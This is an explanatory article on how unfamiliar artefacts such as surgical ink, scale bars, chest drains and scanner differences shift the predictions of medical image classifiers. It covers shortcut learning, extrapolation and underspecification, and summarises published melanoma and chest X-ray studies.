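# How unfamiliar artefacts in medical images affect AI diagnosis

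## What is an unfamiliar artefact in a medical image?

Medical image classifiers are programs that use an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of the skin, to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. An artefact is anything visible in the image that is not evidence of that disease, such as a surgeon's ink, a ruler, a drainage tube or the grain produced by a particular scanner. Radiologists often use the word only for faults in the imaging itself, but research on classifiers uses it more broadly. An artefact is unfamiliar to a classifier if the classifier's training images never contained it, or contained it mainly alongside one diagnosis.

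A collection from Heidelberg University pairs dermoscopy images (magnified, specially lit photographs) of moles and other growths on plain skin with images of the same lesions beside surgical markings. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that some of the markings are real ink, drawn on the patient before a second photograph, and others were added digitally. The lesion and its diagnosis are the same in both images, but a classifier may give different answers. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts an experiment in which markings beside several benign moles led a model to rate them as more dangerous.

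### From a picture to a decision

Developers train a classifier on thousands of images, each with a label such as "melanoma" or "benign". For each image, the classifier computes a score for every label. A training algorithm compares these scores with the correct label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. After many rounds, the weights encode whatever patterns in the pixels best predicted the labels, whether or not they have medical meaning. Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the image and combine the results into a prediction.

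Developers usually hold back some labelled images to test the finished model. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that these test images often differ from those a clinic will produce later, and that the later images arrive without a confirmed diagnosis, so errors on them are hard to count.

Given a new image, the model runs the same calculation and converts its scores into probabilities. Someone still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. That choice means accepting advanced surgery on up to nine benign tumours for every malignant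 one, and it rests on medical judgement about harms, not on statistics. Applied to 894 women, the threshold gave these counts:

| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Model's probability below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as diseased, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy (here, benign) cases that it classifies as healthy, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Raising the threshold would spare some women unnecessary surgery, but the model would miss more cancers.

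Two further measures do not depend on a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. ADNEX did less well on this, since 23% more of the tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. A model can rank patients well and still give wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Similarly, if a ruler in every picture from a new clinic raised every score without changing the ranking, the AUROC would stay the same, but more of the healthy patients would cross the threshold.

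### Kinds of artefact

Some artefacts are on the patient. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians outline areas of interest in red, blue, purple, green or black ink. Hair can also cross the lesion, and the gel between lens and skin can leave bubbles and visible edges.

Other artefacts are separate objects in the field of view, such as rulers, colour charts and adhesive patches in skin images, or drains, pacemakers and other devices in chest X-rays. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) classes a chest X-ray with an implant as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on images without implants. An OOD image differs from the training images in a way that may make the model's prediction unreliable.

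Text and borders form a third group of artefacts. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) explains that dark corners in skin images come from the circular lens of the dermatoscope pressed against the skin or, with non-contact instruments, from lesions on uneven surfaces such as the ear. Some skin images also carry dates and numbers. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists text font among the attributes that correlate with the diagnosis in existing chest X-ray collections.

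The last group of artefacts has no visible outline in the image. They come from differences in scanner manufacturer, hardware and software, and in hospitals' imaging protocols, which *RadEdit* (2023) calls "acquisition shift". Their effects can be too slight for a person to notice. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) first looked for more obvious sources of bias. They marked by hand the presence of dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches in 3,466 skin images, and found only modest correlations between any of these and malignancy. They suggested that models might combine many weak clues, but thought it more likely that the real sources of bias are hard to find, such as subtle differences in equipment or procedure.

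People can also disagree about visible artefacts. For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022), researchers annotated 6,000 real and synthetic images. Their average agreement was above 70% as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for a mixed category that included ink, gel bubbles, patches, dates and reflections.

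A hospital can detect some unfamiliar artefacts from the file's metadata (the record of how and where the picture was taken), which usually shows a new device or site. Metadata does not record ink or colour charts, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses, so software can find them only by analysing the picture. The same is true of hair, gel, dark corners and stray text, and of a drain or pacemaker unless a report or patient record mentions it.

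Metadata can also be missing. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) assembled two decades of skin images for *The HAM10000 dataset*. Some of the material was stored in PowerPoint files, and there was no reliable record of which images were dermoscopic and which were ordinary close-ups, so they had to train a neural network to sort more than 30,000 pictures.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Write *x* for an image and *y* for the diagnosis. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the image. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and Anthony and colleagues define the type of shift most relevant to artefacts, covariate shift, by the same two conditions:

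$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y|x) = p_{\text{test}}(y|x)$$

The mix of images changes without changing the right diagnosis for any given image. Ink is an example, because drawing on the skin does not change whether a mole is a melanoma.

The second condition is an assumption, and whether it holds depends on where the label came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing would not change a laboratory's biopsy result, but it might change a label such as "suspicious", which a dermatologist assigns by looking at the image. The assumption is therefore safest for melanoma labels based on biopsy, though even then the ink must not hide the lesion.

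Two other changes look similar in practice but need separate treatment. One is a new disease, which researchers call semantic shift. The model has no label for the patient's condition, so every answer it can give is wrong, whereas an artefact leaves the correct answer among the available labels. The other is a change in how common the disease is, called prevalence shift. A melanoma model moved from a specialist clinic to general practice will be given far fewer images of melanomas, even if the photographs look the same as before. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) separates prevalence shift from covariate shift because a correction that works for scanner differences can fail when disease rates have changed.

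Prevalence shift is also the easier of the two problems to correct. Castro and colleagues explain that if developers know the new disease rate, they can reweight the training cases to match it. Reweighting cannot add an artefact that is missing from the training images, and Castro and colleagues see no guarantee about how a model will perform under that kind of variation.

### Unseen artefacts and shortcuts

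An unseen artefact is one that did not occur in the training images. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. The standard example of a shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain when the X-ray is taken, so a model can score well by detecting the drain.

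Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put both cases into one formula. They treat an image as a combination of core features *c*, which carry the real evidence for the label, and attributes *a*, such as a ruler. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(c|y)}{P(c)} \cdot \frac{P(a|y,c)}{P(a|c)} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the lesion or lung, and the last is how common the diagnosis is. The middle factor is calculated among images with the same core features, and is how often the artefact occurs with this diagnosis divided by how often it occurs overall. If the artefact is unrelated to the diagnosis, this factor equals 1 and doesn't change the result.

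Suppose that, among training images of lesions that look alike, rulers appear in 30% of the melanomas but 15% of all the images. The middle factor is then 2, so a lesion whose probability of melanoma should be 10% gets 20% when a ruler lies next to it. Anyone with the training data could predict the direction of this error.

An artefact that never appears in the training data has a frequency of zero with every diagnosis and zero overall, so the middle factor in the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The training data therefore do not determine how the model should treat the artefact, and the direction of any error depends on how the network happens to process it.

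A shortcut also falls outside the strict definition of covariate shift. In the training hospital, the drain did carry information about the diagnosis, and if that link is absent elsewhere, p(y|x) has changed as well as p(x). Evidence about shortcuts therefore does not automatically apply to unfamiliar artefacts. An experiment in which a model relies on drains shows that it learned a pattern from its data, but gives little evidence about how it would handle a pacemaker if its training data contained none.

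The same object can be a shortcut for one model and an unseen artefact for another, so researchers studying unseen artefacts have to keep them out of the training images. Anthony and colleagues trained skin classifiers only on images without rulers, ink or colour charts, and set aside 2,358 images with ink and 8,964 with colour charts for testing.

### The public datasets

Most of the research uses a handful of public collections. People often call them "curated", but some are much more selective than others.

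HAM10000 is the most heavily prepared of these datasets. Its 10,015 dermoscopic images come from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Tschandl and colleagues cropped many of the Austrian images around the lesion and corrected images that were too dark or had a yellow or green tint. They removed blurred images, images with obstructing gel bubbles, and any that showed jewellery, clothing or tattoos, since these might identify the patient. They deliberately kept images with hair because it reflects clinical practice. A model trained only on HAM10000 will therefore have been trained on many images with hair but none with tattoos, so a tattoo will be an unfamiliar artefact for it.

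The ISIC archive, run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, combines multiple image collections, including HAM10000. Its yearly challenges drew on different subsets, so "trained on ISIC" can refer to different training sets. Selection also starts before curation. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

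For chest X-rays, curation mostly concerns the labels. *CheXpert* (2019) presents 224,316 radiographs from 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes that the public files have fewer grey levels than the originals. A rule-based program processed the radiologists' reports and marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. Radiologists labelled only the validation set of 200 studies and the test set of 500 by hand. The US National Institutes of Health also used software to extract labels from reports for its ChestX-ray14 dataset. For PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, physicians labelled some of the reports and a neural network labelled the rest. Tubes and pacemakers remain in the images in all three collections.

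Wegley and colleagues recently published the first full count of the artefacts in ISIC 2019, a widely used challenge set of 25,331 images compiled from HAM10000 and two other sources. They traced ink and dark corners by hand, and used a neural network to outline hair and rulers, correcting its output where necessary. Dark corners (vignetting) appear in 9,187 images (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Ink is therefore rare but not unseen, and a model trained on the whole set could have learned to associate it with a diagnosis. Whether it did would depend on how the 621 images divide between melanomas and benign lesions, which the totals don't show.

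## Why can a meaningless mark change a diagnosis?

A classifier applies the same arithmetic to every part of the image and adds up the results. It has no separate step for discarding ink, rulers or tubes, so a mark changes the prediction whenever it changes the total. This can happen in two ways. In shortcut learning, the mark appeared in the training images, mostly with one diagnosis, so training gave it weight in the prediction. In extrapolation, the mark is new to the model but activates filters that training had tuned to other patterns.

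### From pixels to a probability

CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, *CheXNet*, 2017) is a CNN built to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. It is old but follows the usual sequence of steps. Software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer then slides a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by its weights and adds the products. The result is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative results with zero.

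Each filter's results form a feature map, a coarse picture of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and so on through CheXNet's 121 layers. Early layers respond to edges and fine grain, and later ones respond to combinations such as textures and shapes.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out the final steps for a common type of CNN. In GoogLeNet, one of the networks they studied, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells. The network averages the 49 values in each map, a step called global average pooling. It multiplies each average by a weight for the diagnosis and adds the products to get a score, the logit. If *f*ₖ(*i*) is the value of map *k* in cell *i*, then for a diagnosis with two possible answers

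$$z_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} f_k(i), \qquad s = b + \sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here *z*ₖ is the pooled feature, *w*ₖ its weight, *b* a constant, *s* the logit and *p* the probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues rearranged this sum to show how much each cell adds to the score, and used the result to draw heat maps of the regions that contributed to a prediction. A mark at the edge of the picture can affect the score because averaging gives all 49 cells equal weight. A strong response to a ruler in the corner therefore counts as much as an equally strong response to the lesion.

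### A worked example

In this invented example, a melanoma classifier gives a mole a 0.30 probability of being melanoma, which corresponds to a logit of −0.85. A doctor then draws a line beside the mole and photographs it again. In one feature map, the ink raises 2 of the 49 cells by 10 each, so the average over the map rises by 20/49, or 0.41. The classifier gives this average a weight of 3, so the logit rises by 1.22, to 0.38. The probability is now 0.59, although the mole has not changed.

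Adding 1.22 to the logit multiplies the odds of melanoma by 3.4, whatever they were before. This raises a probability of 0.95 to 0.98, which would rarely alter a decision, but it also raises 0.04 to 0.12, which would alter the decision at a clinic that acts on probabilities of 0.10 or more. If the weight were −3 instead of 3, the same ink would lower the original 0.30 to 0.11 and might lead a doctor to miss a melanoma.

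In real networks, a mark usually changes many feature maps at once, and some of the changes cancel out. Each cell in the last map also depends on an area much larger than one forty-ninth of the picture, so ink near a lesion can alter the cells that cover the lesion. Some networks pool by keeping only the largest value in each map. In those networks, a mark has an effect only if it produces a stronger response than everything else in the image.

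A mark can also change the feature maps without affecting the answer, if the weights on those features are close to zero or their effects cancel out. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined this in a model that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The researchers froze the trained model and fitted a new final layer to its features to predict which scanner took the image. This layer reached an AUROC of 0.91, so the features contained plenty of information about the scanner. But the weights for body parts and the weights for scanners pointed in almost unrelated directions, which suggests that the original model made little use of that information.

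The researchers then trained models on a subset in which about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. The two sets of weights became more aligned, while accuracy stayed about the same. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared only the last layer and did not swap the scanner to see whether the model's answer changed. Still, it suggests that models come to rely on a scanner's traces when those traces are linked to the label in the training data.

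### Shortcut learning

Training creates that reliance through many small corrections. With the standard error measure for two-class problems, called cross-entropy, each training image changes the weight on feature *k* in proportion to

$$(y - p)\,z_k$$

where *y* is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion. Suppose feature *k* responds to rulers. Every melanoma photographed with a ruler then pushes the weight up, and every benign lesion with a ruler pushes it down. If rulers accompany melanomas more often than the look of the lesions would explain, the increases outweigh the decreases until the predictions match the frequencies in the data. In the earlier example, where a ruler should turn a probability of 10% into 20%, the ruler would end up adding 0.81 to the logit. The procedure treats a ruler and an irregular border in the same way, because using either one reduces the error.

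Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general account of this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network relied on location instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape.

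Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly and pass a test on held-out pictures from the same source. This usual test cannot reveal a shortcut because its pictures contain the same coincidence. A test can distinguish the two rules only if it includes pictures where the coincidence does not hold.

Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why a network would prefer a shortcut to the real evidence. Once a simple rule predicts the labels well, cross-entropy loss does little to drive further learning, and the usual training algorithms favour simple functions. The network's design also matters. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not have learned the location shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a feature predicts the label with how easily a model can extract it. Linear models had relatively little bias towards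 easily extracted features, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create such a bias. A ruler has straight, high-contrast edges, so it is probably far easier to extract than the subtle signs of an early melanoma.

However, Murali, Puli and colleagues stress in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that only some misleading correlations in a dataset become shortcuts. Counting how often rulers appear with melanomas shows that a shortcut is possible, but someone still has to test whether the model uses it. Collecting more images of the same kind is unlikely to remove these correlations, because large datasets usually retain such biases, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

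### Extrapolation

If no training image contained ink, the network was never corrected for how it responded to ink. Its filters still produce numbers when ink appears, because a filter responds to any patch that resembles its pattern. A filter tuned to dark streaks at the border of a melanoma might respond to a pen stroke, and the network would then apply the weight it learned for streaks to the stroke. Some filters may come from non-medical images. Rajpurkar and colleagues started CheXNet from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it may have kept responses to objects that appear in no X-ray.

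Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) suggest in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* that an unseen artefact can resemble intensity patterns that a model has learned to associate with a diagnosis. They trained skin and breast ultrasound classifiers only on images without rulers or annotations, then tested them on images with these marks. Some of the resulting predictions were as confident as those on familiar images, and they offer this resemblance as one explanation.

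Their other explanation is a mathematical result from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each. If someone takes an input *x* and multiplies all its values by an ever larger number *α*, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for two classes is

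$$s(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + a$$

where *v* and *a* are fixed. Unless *v·x* is exactly zero, the logit grows without limit in one direction, and the probability of one class approaches 1. With *v·x* = 0.5 and *a* = −1, for example, the probability is 0.98 at *α* = 10 and 0.9999 at *α* = 20. No new evidence has arrived in between.

The theorem applies only to networks built from linear steps (including convolutions), ReLU or similar units, and average or max pooling. It also requires that no region give two classes identical coefficients, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The result then holds for almost every direction, but only if the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a limited range, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

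Their experiments show that classifiers can still be highly confident when pixel values stay within the permitted range. They scaled up random noise until ordinary classifiers of digits and small photographs were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to valid values. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Results were mixed for less extreme inputs. A network trained on the photographs had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test set and 0.83 on smoothed noise. For a network trained on handwritten digits, average confidence fell from 0.99 on the test set to 0.46 on smoothed noise.

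None of these inputs resembles a photograph of a mole with a pen line beside it, which is ordinary in most respects. The result therefore shows that nothing built into a ReLU network lowers its confidence as images grow stranger, but not that its confidence will be high for any particular artefact. Hein and colleagues proved in the same paper that confidence does fall in another type of classifier, the radial basis function network. Its output depends on the input's distance from stored examples, and it gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

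### Which layers respond to which marks

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) found in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* that the visual complexity of a shortcut, such as a mark on an image, correlates with how deep in the network it appears and how much the network relies on it.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) later ran a larger set of experiments in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They added artificial marks to chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect pneumothorax, and to skin images from ISIC 2017. One mark was faint random noise over the whole picture, to imitate the effect of a scanner or protocol. The other was a small square in a fixed or random place, to imitate a hospital tag or a device.

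Boland and colleagues attached a probe to each intermediate layer of the network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from that layer's output alone, and they measured its confidence by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. They compared a network trained on the original X-rays with networks trained on X-rays in which the mark perfectly matched the disease label. With noise, the probes became far too confident in the earliest layers, while with squares, most of the excess confidence appeared only in later layers. They think this is because noise, unlike the squares, consists of simple local patterns that need little processing.

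Evidence from real artefacts is thinner. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, attached probes to MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 of 16 blocks of layers and then rose. It rose in patients with a pneumothorax whether or not they had a chest drain. A late rise would fit detection of a localised object such as a drain, but this pattern would also fit later layers simply detecting the disease. In a second dataset, confidence rose early, as expected for differences between X-ray machines. But one of the two manufacturers contributed only four positive test cases, and its images also carried a letter "R", so Pedersen and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

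Boland and colleagues also compared shortcut learning with extrapolation directly, by using the same marks for both. They measured the gap in sensitivity between test images with and without the mark. The gap ranges from 0, where the mark made no difference to the share of diseased patients the model detected, to 1, where the model detected all of them in one group and none in the other.

| Mark | Gap when the mark was absent from training | Gap when it matched the label 75% of the time | Gap when it always matched the label |
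|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, noise | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-ray, fixed square | 0.02 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-ray, random square | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Skin, noise | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Skin, random square | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The squares barely affected predictions when the model had never seen them, but dominated them when they had perfectly matched the label in training. Noise, by contrast, disturbed models that had never been trained on it. On skin images, the gap was larger for unseen noise (0.41) than for noise that had partly matched the label (0.25). Training on some noisy images of both classes may have made the model less sensitive to noise, and this may have outweighed the harm from a weak shortcut. Unseen noise also lowered the AUROC on skin images from 0.81 to 0.75, whereas unseen squares barely changed it. Boland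 and colleagues suspect that noise destroys fine texture that the model needs. If so, an unfamiliar artefact can remove real evidence as well as add false evidence. The small effect of unseen squares may not apply to pacemakers or rulers, which are much more complex.

### Models that differ only by chance

Because models extrapolate, two that perform equally well on every ordinary test can still react differently to a new mark. In another invented example, two melanoma classifiers each have a feature map that stays at zero on all the available images. Their weights on that feature are 3 and −3, but testing on those images cannot distinguish them. If ink then activates the feature as in the worked example, the first model's predicted probability of melanoma rises from 0.30 to 0.59, while the second's falls from 0.30 to 0.11.

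In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, rather than the data, then determine which of these models it returns. One such choice is the random seed, the number that sets a network's random starting weights.

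Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUROCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training, and a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The standard test would have given a hospital no reason to prefer either of these two copies.

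The pattern was stronger in everyday photographs. Across 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The results from ten skin models were weaker. Their accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

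They contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, such as a model's reliance on surgical ink. If doctors mark the lesions they already suspect, ink helps predict the diagnosis in the training data, and the model with the best test score has to use it. Retraining with another random seed should then reproduce the fault. In underspecification, the training data don't determine how the model responds to a mark, so retraining may produce a different fault or none.

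### Which way the errors go

When a model learns a shortcut, its errors depend on how the mark was linked to the diagnosis in the training data. If the mark was associated with disease, the model overestimates the probability of disease in healthy patients with the mark and underestimates it in diseased patients without it. Shortcuts therefore also harm patients whose images contain no artefact. For example, a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains would tend to miss patients who have not yet been treated. The errors should grow as the link becomes stronger, as they did in Boland and colleagues' experiments.

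Extrapolation causes errors only in images that contain the new mark, and the training labels do not indicate whether those errors will raise or lower the predicted probability. The same mark may raise the probability for one lesion and lower it for another, or shift the predictions of two copies of a model in opposite directions. The average change across many patients can then be close to zero even though many diagnoses have changed. A study that reports only the average could miss this, so it also needs to count how many predictions crossed the decision threshold.

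Researchers need to know what was in the training images to tell whether a model learned a mark as a shortcut or is reacting to one it never saw. The direction of the errors is not conclusive on its own. An unseen mark that happens to resemble a sign of melanoma could raise the scores of many lesions in many models, just as a shortcut would. Errors that differ between models don't rule out a shortcut either, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models can learn different shortcuts even when only the random seed changes.

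## How much do ink, rulers and other marks change melanoma predictions?

The largest measured effects come from Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial melanoma classifier made by the German company FotoFinder Systems and approved in Europe as a medical device. In several tests, it flagged more than half of benign moles as suspicious when a mark appeared in the picture. It scores each lesion from 0 to 1, and scores above about 0.5 count as suspicious. Researchers have tested it with ink, scale bars and dark corners.

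The tests show how much each mark changes the predictions. Because FotoFinder has published little about its training images, the tests don't show whether the network had learned a mark as a shortcut or was reacting to something new. Experiments on research models, whose training images are public, help distinguish these two explanations.

### Surgical ink

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test on 130 lesions (107 benign moles, or nevi, and 23 melanomas). The researchers photographed each lesion with and without gentian violet, a purple dye used to mark skin before surgery. They made a third set by cropping the images by hand to remove the ink. At that time, the network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

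| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% |

Ink added 41 false alarms among the 107 moles. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap (76.0% to 89.8% without ink, 36.7% to 55.2% with it). The change in sensitivity is much weaker evidence that ink affects predictions, because it comes from a single melanoma.

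What these false alarms would mean for a clinic depends on how common melanoma is there. In the test, 18% of the lesions were melanomas. Suppose that the figure in a clinic is 5%, so that 1,000 lesions include 50 melanomas. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged lesions that really are melanomas, is then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.05 \times \text{sensitivity}}{0.05 \times \text{sensitivity} + 0.95 \times (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

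Without ink, the classifier would flag about 48 melanomas and 151 benign lesions, for a PPV of 24%. With ink in every picture, it would flag all 50 melanomas and about 515 benign lesions, for a PPV of 9%. A doctor who removed every flagged lesion would remove about 11 for each melanoma found, compared with about 4 without ink. This calculation assumes that the clinic's benign lesions are as easy to recognise as the 107 moles in the test.

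A clinic could overlook the problem if it checked only its overall results. If one picture in ten contained ink, specificity across all pictures would fall from 84% to 80%, even though the model would mistake more than half of the benign lesions in the inked pictures for melanoma.

The AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.922, much less than specificity did. Ink raised the scores and pushed many moles over the threshold, but most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. A higher threshold for inked pictures could therefore recover some of the lost specificity, but only if the clinic knew which pictures contained ink.

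Comparing inked pictures with ink-free ones is a better way to measure the ink's effect than comparing them with cropped ones. The cropped images produced 14 fewer false alarms than the ink-free pictures, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing the ink. It also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

Heat maps of the network's responses linked the false alarms to the markings. The researchers suggested that ink may have appeared mostly with melanomas in the training images, which would make it a shortcut for identifying them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and extrapolation could also have raised the scores.

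If ink acts as a shortcut, it should have a different effect in models whose training images linked it to another diagnosis. Results from the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition for skin classifiers, offer some evidence of this. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) cites an average sensitivity of 70% for melanoma, but 53% for melanomas with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks were more common with actinic keratosis (a rough patch that can turn into cancer) and basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads). Sensitivity was 80% for melanomas on palms and soles, where lesions in the training data were more often melanomas.

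These groups contain different lesions, so the inked melanomas may have been harder to recognise. Still, the results fit the shortcut explanation. They also mean a clinic cannot assume that ink will only cause false alarms, because in another model ink may be associated with missed melanomas.

### Ink that was absent from training

The clearest test of unseen ink comes from Anthony and colleagues, who trained networks on 25,266 artefact-free ISIC images to separate malignant from benign lesions. They then compared the networks' accuracy on test images with and without ink. Averaged over 25 networks of the same small design, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for purple ink and 9 points lower for black ink.

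Networks trained without ink cannot have learned to use it as a shortcut, and averaging across networks makes it unlikely that one badly trained network caused the drop. How much of the drop the ink caused is less certain, because the inked and ink-free images show different lesions.

A different mix of lesions can change accuracy even without any ink. For example, a hypothetical classifier that detects 60% of malignant lesions and correctly clears 95% of benign ones would be right 88% of the time if 20% of the lesions were malignant, but only 67% of the time if 80% were. The actual difference in mix may be much smaller, but doctors do not choose which lesions to mark at random. The comparison between ink colours has the same problem, because purple and black ink also appeared beside different lesions.

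Accuracy also combines missed cancers with false alarms, so these figures do not show which became more common. In Boland and colleagues' experiments, small squares absent from training changed sensitivity on skin images by only 5 or 6 percentage points. Ink may have a larger effect because it varies more in colour and shape and can cover part of the lesion, but different lesions could also explain some of the gap.

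The 2019 experiment used paired photographs, but the training images were unknown. Anthony and colleagues knew which images had been used for training, but had no photographs of the same lesions with and without ink. Taking such pairs and giving them to networks that had never been trained on images with ink would measure the effect more directly.

### Scale bars

A scale bar is a small ruler that shows the size of a lesion. For *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions. They made six sets with different bars and kept one without, for a total of 910 images. The network in Moleanalyzer-Pro had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images.

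Without a bar, the network flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas and 13 of the 107 moles, for a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars significantly reduced specificity, to between 43.9% and 0%. The network flagged at least 60 moles with each of these bars, and all 107 with the worst one. The other two did not significantly change specificity. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% with every bar.

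Judging by these figures, the worst bar made the classifier useless. It flagged every mole but missed at least one melanoma, since it never detected more than 22 of the 23. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, slightly less than 5% of the flagged lesions would be melanomas, so a doctor would do no worse by choosing lesions at random.

Only two bars significantly reduced the AUROC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. At least two of the four harmful bars therefore seem to have raised the scores without greatly changing their order, much as ink did. For the worst-affected set, changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the network could barely rank the lesions.

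The lesions were the same in every set, so the differences must come from the bars and how the network had learned to respond to them. The network may have used some bars as shortcuts. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers tend to accompany malignant lesions. If one manufacturer's bar was common in images from a specialist centre with many melanomas, the network might have learned to associate that design with melanoma.

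Alternatively, some bars may have been unfamiliar and the network may have been extrapolating. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require counting how often each bar appeared in the training images, and with which diagnoses.

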